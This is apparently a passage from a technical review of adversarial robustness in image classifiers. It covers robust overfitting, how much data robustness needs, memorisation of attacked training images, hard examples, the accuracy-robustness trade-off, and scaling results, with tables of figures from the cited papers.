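The gap between training and test images grows late in training, an effect called robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy throughout. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images was still falling.

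It also occurred on other datasets and in both norms. In the table, "final" is the average over the last five passes.

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

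Under standard training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off, so engineers tend to train for as long as they can. With adversarial training, this habit had distorted comparisons between methods. The 56.6% robust accuracy reported for TRADES came from a model saved soon after the first learning rate cut. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%. Ordinary adversarial training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% with the same network design and attack. Much of the apparent progress in training methods had come from stopping early.

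Using test accuracy to choose when to stop training is a form of cheating, but it made little difference here. When the researchers used 1,000 held-out training images to choose instead, a smaller network reached 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when they used the test set.

They also tried penalties on the size of the weights, cutout, mixup and smoother learning rate schedules, but only extra data did clearly better than early stopping. Adding 500,000 images labelled by a standard classifier, and still stopping early, raised the smaller network's robust accuracy to 59.8%.

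Early stopping prevents the late fall in robust accuracy, but even at its best point, the CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks still failed on 43% of test images. Wei and colleagues' explanation, that networks late in training drop the features that classes share, also addresses only the late fall. Much of the gap is there from the start and needs a different explanation.

### How much data robustness needs

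Schmidt and colleagues proved that high robust accuracy can require far more training data than high clean accuracy. In their model, the inputs of two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same variance in every coordinate.

Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, each with a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simple linear classifier reverses the sign of training examples from the second class, then uses the average of all the examples as its weights. With a single training example, each weight is 1 plus an error of typical size 5, so the weights are mostly noise. On a new, unmodified input from the first class, these errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up the weighted coordinates. The score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier misclassifies fewer than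 one in a thousand such inputs.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.25 lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. Errors in the weights add up in that sum rather than cancelling. The sum is about 40,700, so the attack lowers the score by about 10,200, and the classifier is right only about half the time. With four training examples, the typical error in each weight falls to 2.5, the attack lowers the score by only 5,400, and the error rate under attack is well below 1%.

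In the general theorem, the noise can grow in proportion to d^(1/4), where d is the number of coordinates. One example is then enough for a clean error rate of 1%, while a robust error rate of 1% can be reached with a constant multiple of ε²√d examples. With fewer than about ε²√d / ln d examples, every learning algorithm, linear or not, has an expected error rate under attack of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which for large d is close to the error rate of always giving the same answer.

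In this model, the only obstacle to robustness is a shortage of data. A classifier that used the true means as weights would almost never be wrong under an attack of 0.25, which would lower its score from 10,000 to 7,500. But nobody could find such a classifier from one example.

How much extra data robustness requires depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model of the data, every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes small changes, so it needs no more data for robustness than for clean accuracy. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, and adding a rounding step to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed to be robust. (The threshold that Tramèr and Boneh found in the first layer of an MNIST network has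 much the same effect.) This is a good reason not to expect MNIST results to hold for photographs.

Real images do not follow either distribution, so the theorem doesn't give the number of photographs needed. But as the training set grew in the 2018 experiments on images of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. The gain that Rice and colleagues got from extra images also suggests that robust accuracy needs more data.

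### Protecting the training images alone

Large networks fit nearly all of the attacked training images, even with too little data to become robust on new ones. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2023) give a construction that shows how a network can do this without any robustness on new images.

An accurate but fragile classifier can be patched to give each training image's label to every input within the attack budget of that image, with its other answers unchanged. These regions never conflict if the classes are more than twice the budget apart. The patched classifier resists every attack on the training images and is as accurate as before on clean test images. But its decision boundary has moved only around the training images, so attacks on most new images work as well as they did before.

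The patches need fairly few extra weights. The number grows in proportion to the number of training images times the number of coordinates, up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, that product is about 154 million. Li and Li also proved that, for some data distributions, any ReLU network that is robust on new inputs needs a number of weights that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. This is a worst-case result, and photographs may require fewer weights.

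A construction shows only that such a network exists, so they also analysed training. In their model, each input has one patch with a signal that determines its class, and the other patches contain only noise. The attacker can weaken the signal almost to zero but can't reverse it or change the noise. Early in training, the network learns enough of the signal to classify unmodified inputs. The attacked inputs contain hardly any signal, so learning more of it barely lowers their loss, and the network instead memorises the noise in each training input. By the end of training, clean test error and robust training error are both close to zero, but robust test error is at least about 50%.

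*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* reports the opposite result, in which adversarial training made a similar two-layer network learn the robust feature. The attack in that model left much of the robust feature intact, so what a network learns from attacked inputs may depend largely on how much of the useful signal survives the attack.

In a simulation with 20 training examples, robust accuracy was 100% on the training data and 17.5% on the test data, while clean test accuracy was 98.5%. The attacker's perturbation budget equalled the strength of the signal, so the attacker could erase the signal and no classifier could have beaten guessing on attacked test data. The simulation is therefore better evidence of memorisation than of the size of the gap between robust training and test accuracy.

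### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With very little data, this kind of memorisation can leave a network less robust than standard training would. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, proved this for linear classifiers with fewer training examples than coordinates. In their data, the first coordinate is r/2 in one class and −r/2 in the other, and the rest are noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, so the true class never changes.

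Because there are so few examples, the noise alone is enough to separate them, with some margin γ. The maximum-margin classifier combines the two sources, giving the signal a weight proportional to r/2 − ε, where ε is the training budget, and the noise a total weight proportional to γ. A larger budget therefore makes it rely less on the only coordinate that matters. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the error rate under a test attack of size ε′ is

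Φ( −(r/2 − ε)(r/2 − ε′) / γ )

which rises with the training budget ε. The table uses r = 12 and γ = 4.5, which is about what 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions would give.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training, budget 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, unmodified inputs | Nearly 0% | 2.3% |
| Error rate under attack, budget 4.5 | 2.3% | 31% |

Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in photographs. On a version of Waterbirds, they let the attacker change the lighting on the bird. Adversarial training against this attack gave a higher error rate under attack than standard training when the training set was small, and a lower one when it was larger. With 20 images, adversarial training made the network slightly less likely to change its answer under attack but raised the clean error rate by much more. Attacks that placed small black squares on CIFAR-10 images gave similar results.

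These attacks are visible and directly target the object that the network has to recognise. The usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks spread their changes over the whole image, so the result is not a general warning about small datasets. It does show that training on attacked inputs is not always safe, even when the network later faces the same attack.

### Hard examples

If memorisation is the problem, some training images should do more harm than others. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, then removed 10,000.

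| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.7% | 53.4% |

Removing the hard images, a fifth of the data, made the network more robust, which is surprising because more data usually improves robustness considerably. It also lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, so those images contained useful information.

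Other tests suggest that this information is non-robust. Standard training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.6% test accuracy, about the same as the 78.5% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images gave only 19.9% clean accuracy and a below-chance 8.7% robust accuracy, while the easiest gave 61.6% and 39.6%.

The timing also fits, because robust accuracy on the hard training images began to climb after the researchers cut the learning rate, just as robust accuracy on the test images began to fall. Accuracy on the easy images hardly changed then. The network classified none of the 5,000 hardest images correctly under attack when the researchers left them out of training, but it could reach 100% when they included them. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose these images for being difficult.

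Lee and colleagues propose keeping the hard images but training on softer labels for them, which give some probability to the other classes. On CIFAR-10 this raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 54.0% with almost no change in clean accuracy (87.2% and 87.1%). Some of the harm therefore comes from training the network to make confident predictions on images it can't classify robustly, rather than from the images themselves. Lee and Chung found that a small network misclassified thousands of training images on every run, which suggests that the number of such images depends on the network as well as the data.

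### Whether clean accuracy has to fall

Nearly every robust network in this report has lower clean accuracy than its standard counterpart. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that this loss may be unavoidable, and proved that it is unavoidable for one data distribution. Tramèr and Boneh later adapted that distribution for their proof about conflicting norms.

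As in that later proof, the data have one strong feature and d weak ones with variance 1. Here the strong feature is right with probability 0.95, and each weak feature has a mean of 2/√d times the class. The average of the weak features has the right sign with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%. An ℓ∞ attack of twice their mean reverses the sign of that mean, so the average is right only 2.3% of the time. When d is large, the attack is far too small to flip the strong feature.

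| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Weak features only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Best combination for clean accuracy | 99.2% | 10% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier has a clean error rate of δ, then its robust accuracy is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

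which is 19δ when p is 0.95. A clean accuracy of 96% allows a robust accuracy of at most 76%, and 99% allows at most 19%.

The proof relies on inputs where the strong and weak features disagree. In 5% of unmodified inputs, the strong feature indicates the wrong class. A classifier with only 1% error over all inputs must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of these cases. In the other 95%, where the strong feature is right, the attack changes the weak features to disagree with it. These attacked inputs look exactly like the first kind, so the classifier again follows the weak features and predicts the wrong class.

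More data doesn't help, because the bound applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly. Kumano reached the same conclusion using overlapping normal distributions.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes, by contrast, that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to real image tasks. It measured the distances between images of different classes in standard datasets and found that they were more than twice the usual attack budget. A classifier that is both accurate and robust must therefore exist. For example, it could give each input the class of the nearest image among all the images that could ever occur. An attacked image stays within the budget of its original and is further than that from every image of another class, so the classifier's answer doesn't change.

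Both results are correct, because they are about different situations. In Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, the classes overlap, and a small attack can turn a typical input of one class into a plausible input of the other. The image datasets show no such overlap. (The 2020 paper allows that classes might come closer in an unlimited supply of images, but such pairs are too rare to turn up in the test sets.)

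However, a robust classifier can exist without anyone being able to train it. The nearest-image rule needs every possible image. With only the training set to compare against, a new dog image may be closer to a training image of a cat than to any of a dog. In Schmidt and colleagues' example, a robust and accurate classifier existed but could not be learned from one input, and Li and Li's exponential lower bound holds even when the classes are well separated. So on ordinary image datasets at the usual budgets, the lost accuracy seems to come more from limited data, limited networks and imperfect training than from a conflict in the images themselves. This is encouraging in principle, but it doesn't establish how much data or how large a network would be enough.

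Whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy also depends on the size of the training set. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues trained networks with ordinary ℓ2 attacks on subsets of different sizes. With few examples, adversarial training *raised* clean accuracy, clearly on MNIST and less so on CIFAR-10. As the training set grew, standard training overtook it. Learning to ignore small changes to the input seems to give a network useful information about the task that it no longer needs once it has plenty of data.

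### What robustness costs now

Papers on robust training usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy of the same design after standard training. Bunzel collected this baseline for 186 models on the RobustBench leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024. He used a closely related design for about half of them, because no exact baseline was available. The last two columns of the table give the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

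| Dataset and budget | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Loss, same or related design | Loss, same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Only two robust models were more accurate on clean images than their baselines, both by about 0.4 points. But the averages include old and weak models, and the best robust models lose less clean accuracy. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 has 93.6% clean accuracy. That is 2.4 points below a standard WideResNet-28-10, a smaller network of the same family, and 5.9 points below the best standard classifier of any design, which reaches 99.5%.

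The measured drop in accuracy therefore depends a good deal on the choice of baseline. A comparison with the best standard model combines the drop from robust training with the drop from using an older design. The ImageNet baselines, however, use the original training recipes rather than later, improved ones, so the 8.5-point drop may be an underestimate.

The loss is much larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the budget is the same and both datasets have 50,000 training images. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so it has a tenth as many images per class, and a larger loss is roughly what one would expect if data were the bottleneck. But its classes are also more alike, which could explain the difference too, and the benchmark can't separate the two explanations.

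New training methods continue to reduce the loss of clean accuracy, but slowly. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked at correctly classified training images whose predicted class an attack could change with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. When they varied how strongly they perturbed these images during training, the network's robustness hardly changed, but its clean accuracy was higher with mild perturbations. For images further from the decision boundary, full-strength attacks were essential.

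Their method therefore uses weaker attacks on the images near the boundary. It also makes two randomly altered copies of each image and adds a loss term that trains the network to respond to a blend of the attacked copies with the same blend of its outputs for the unattacked ones. This is meant to make the output change gradually as the input does. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, replacing ordinary adversarial training with this method raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.6% to 58.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.0% to 25.7%.

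Both measures improved together, so ordinary adversarial training had not reached the limit of what these networks could do. Like the methods that target excess margin, this one improves results by treating images differently according to their distance from the decision boundary. But each measure rose by only about a point, so most of the loss remains.

The size of larger gains can depend on the attack used to measure them. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, added a small module that rescales a network's internal activity. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 9.5 points under a 20-round PGD attack, from 49.1% to 58.7%, but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack, from 44.3% to 47.3%. Clean accuracy fell slightly. Lee and colleagues' softer labels similarly raised accuracy on house numbers by 23.7 points under PGD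 but by 6.8 under a stronger attack. In both cases, most of the apparent gain came from making PGD less effective, and only the smaller figure could reflect a decision boundary that is further from the data.

### Growth with model size and data

Larger networks are more robust, even though they are also better at memorising the training data. In 2020, Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting at every network width they tried, but both the best and the final robust accuracy generally improved with width. Li and Li found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images rose from 64.2% to 99.6% as they made a network ten times as wide. The gap in robust accuracy between training and test images stayed large at first, then slowly shrank at the largest sizes. Networks much larger than needed to fit the data seem to do best.

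Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) studied how far scale can improve robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using large sets of synthetic training images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports that in that study, robust accuracy grew with the size of the network and the dataset but was heading for a plateau near 90%. Poor synthetic images limited the benefit of scale.

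The plateau exists partly because some attacked images no longer clearly show their original class and fool people too. If the estimate is right, the current leader's robust accuracy of 75.28% should be compared with about 90% rather than 100%, which leaves about 15 points that better models could still gain. But the plateau is extrapolated from smaller models, and a different training method could follow a different curve.

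Zimmerli and colleagues studied a broader kind of robustness. They tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against image changes with no size limit, including coloured masks over the image, added objects, common corruptions and artistic renditions. Most of the models had not been adversarially trained, and the changes were not tailored to any particular network.

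On average, when training data increased tenfold, the share of images whose classification a change could flip fell by 3.2 percentage points. At that rate, a 10-point reduction would take about 1,500 times as much data. A tenfold increase in model size lowered the share by 13.4 points, but the two effects are hard to separate because the models with more data also tended to be larger. Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of the changed images, slightly fewer than models trained on about 155 times as many images that were less carefully selected.

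They also fine-tuned three standard ResNet-50 networks on images partly covered by coloured geometric masks. The networks became more robust to masks with other shapes and arrangements, but not to masks in new colours. Six people who tried the task with one such mask were right more than 93% of the time, even when it hid much of the picture.
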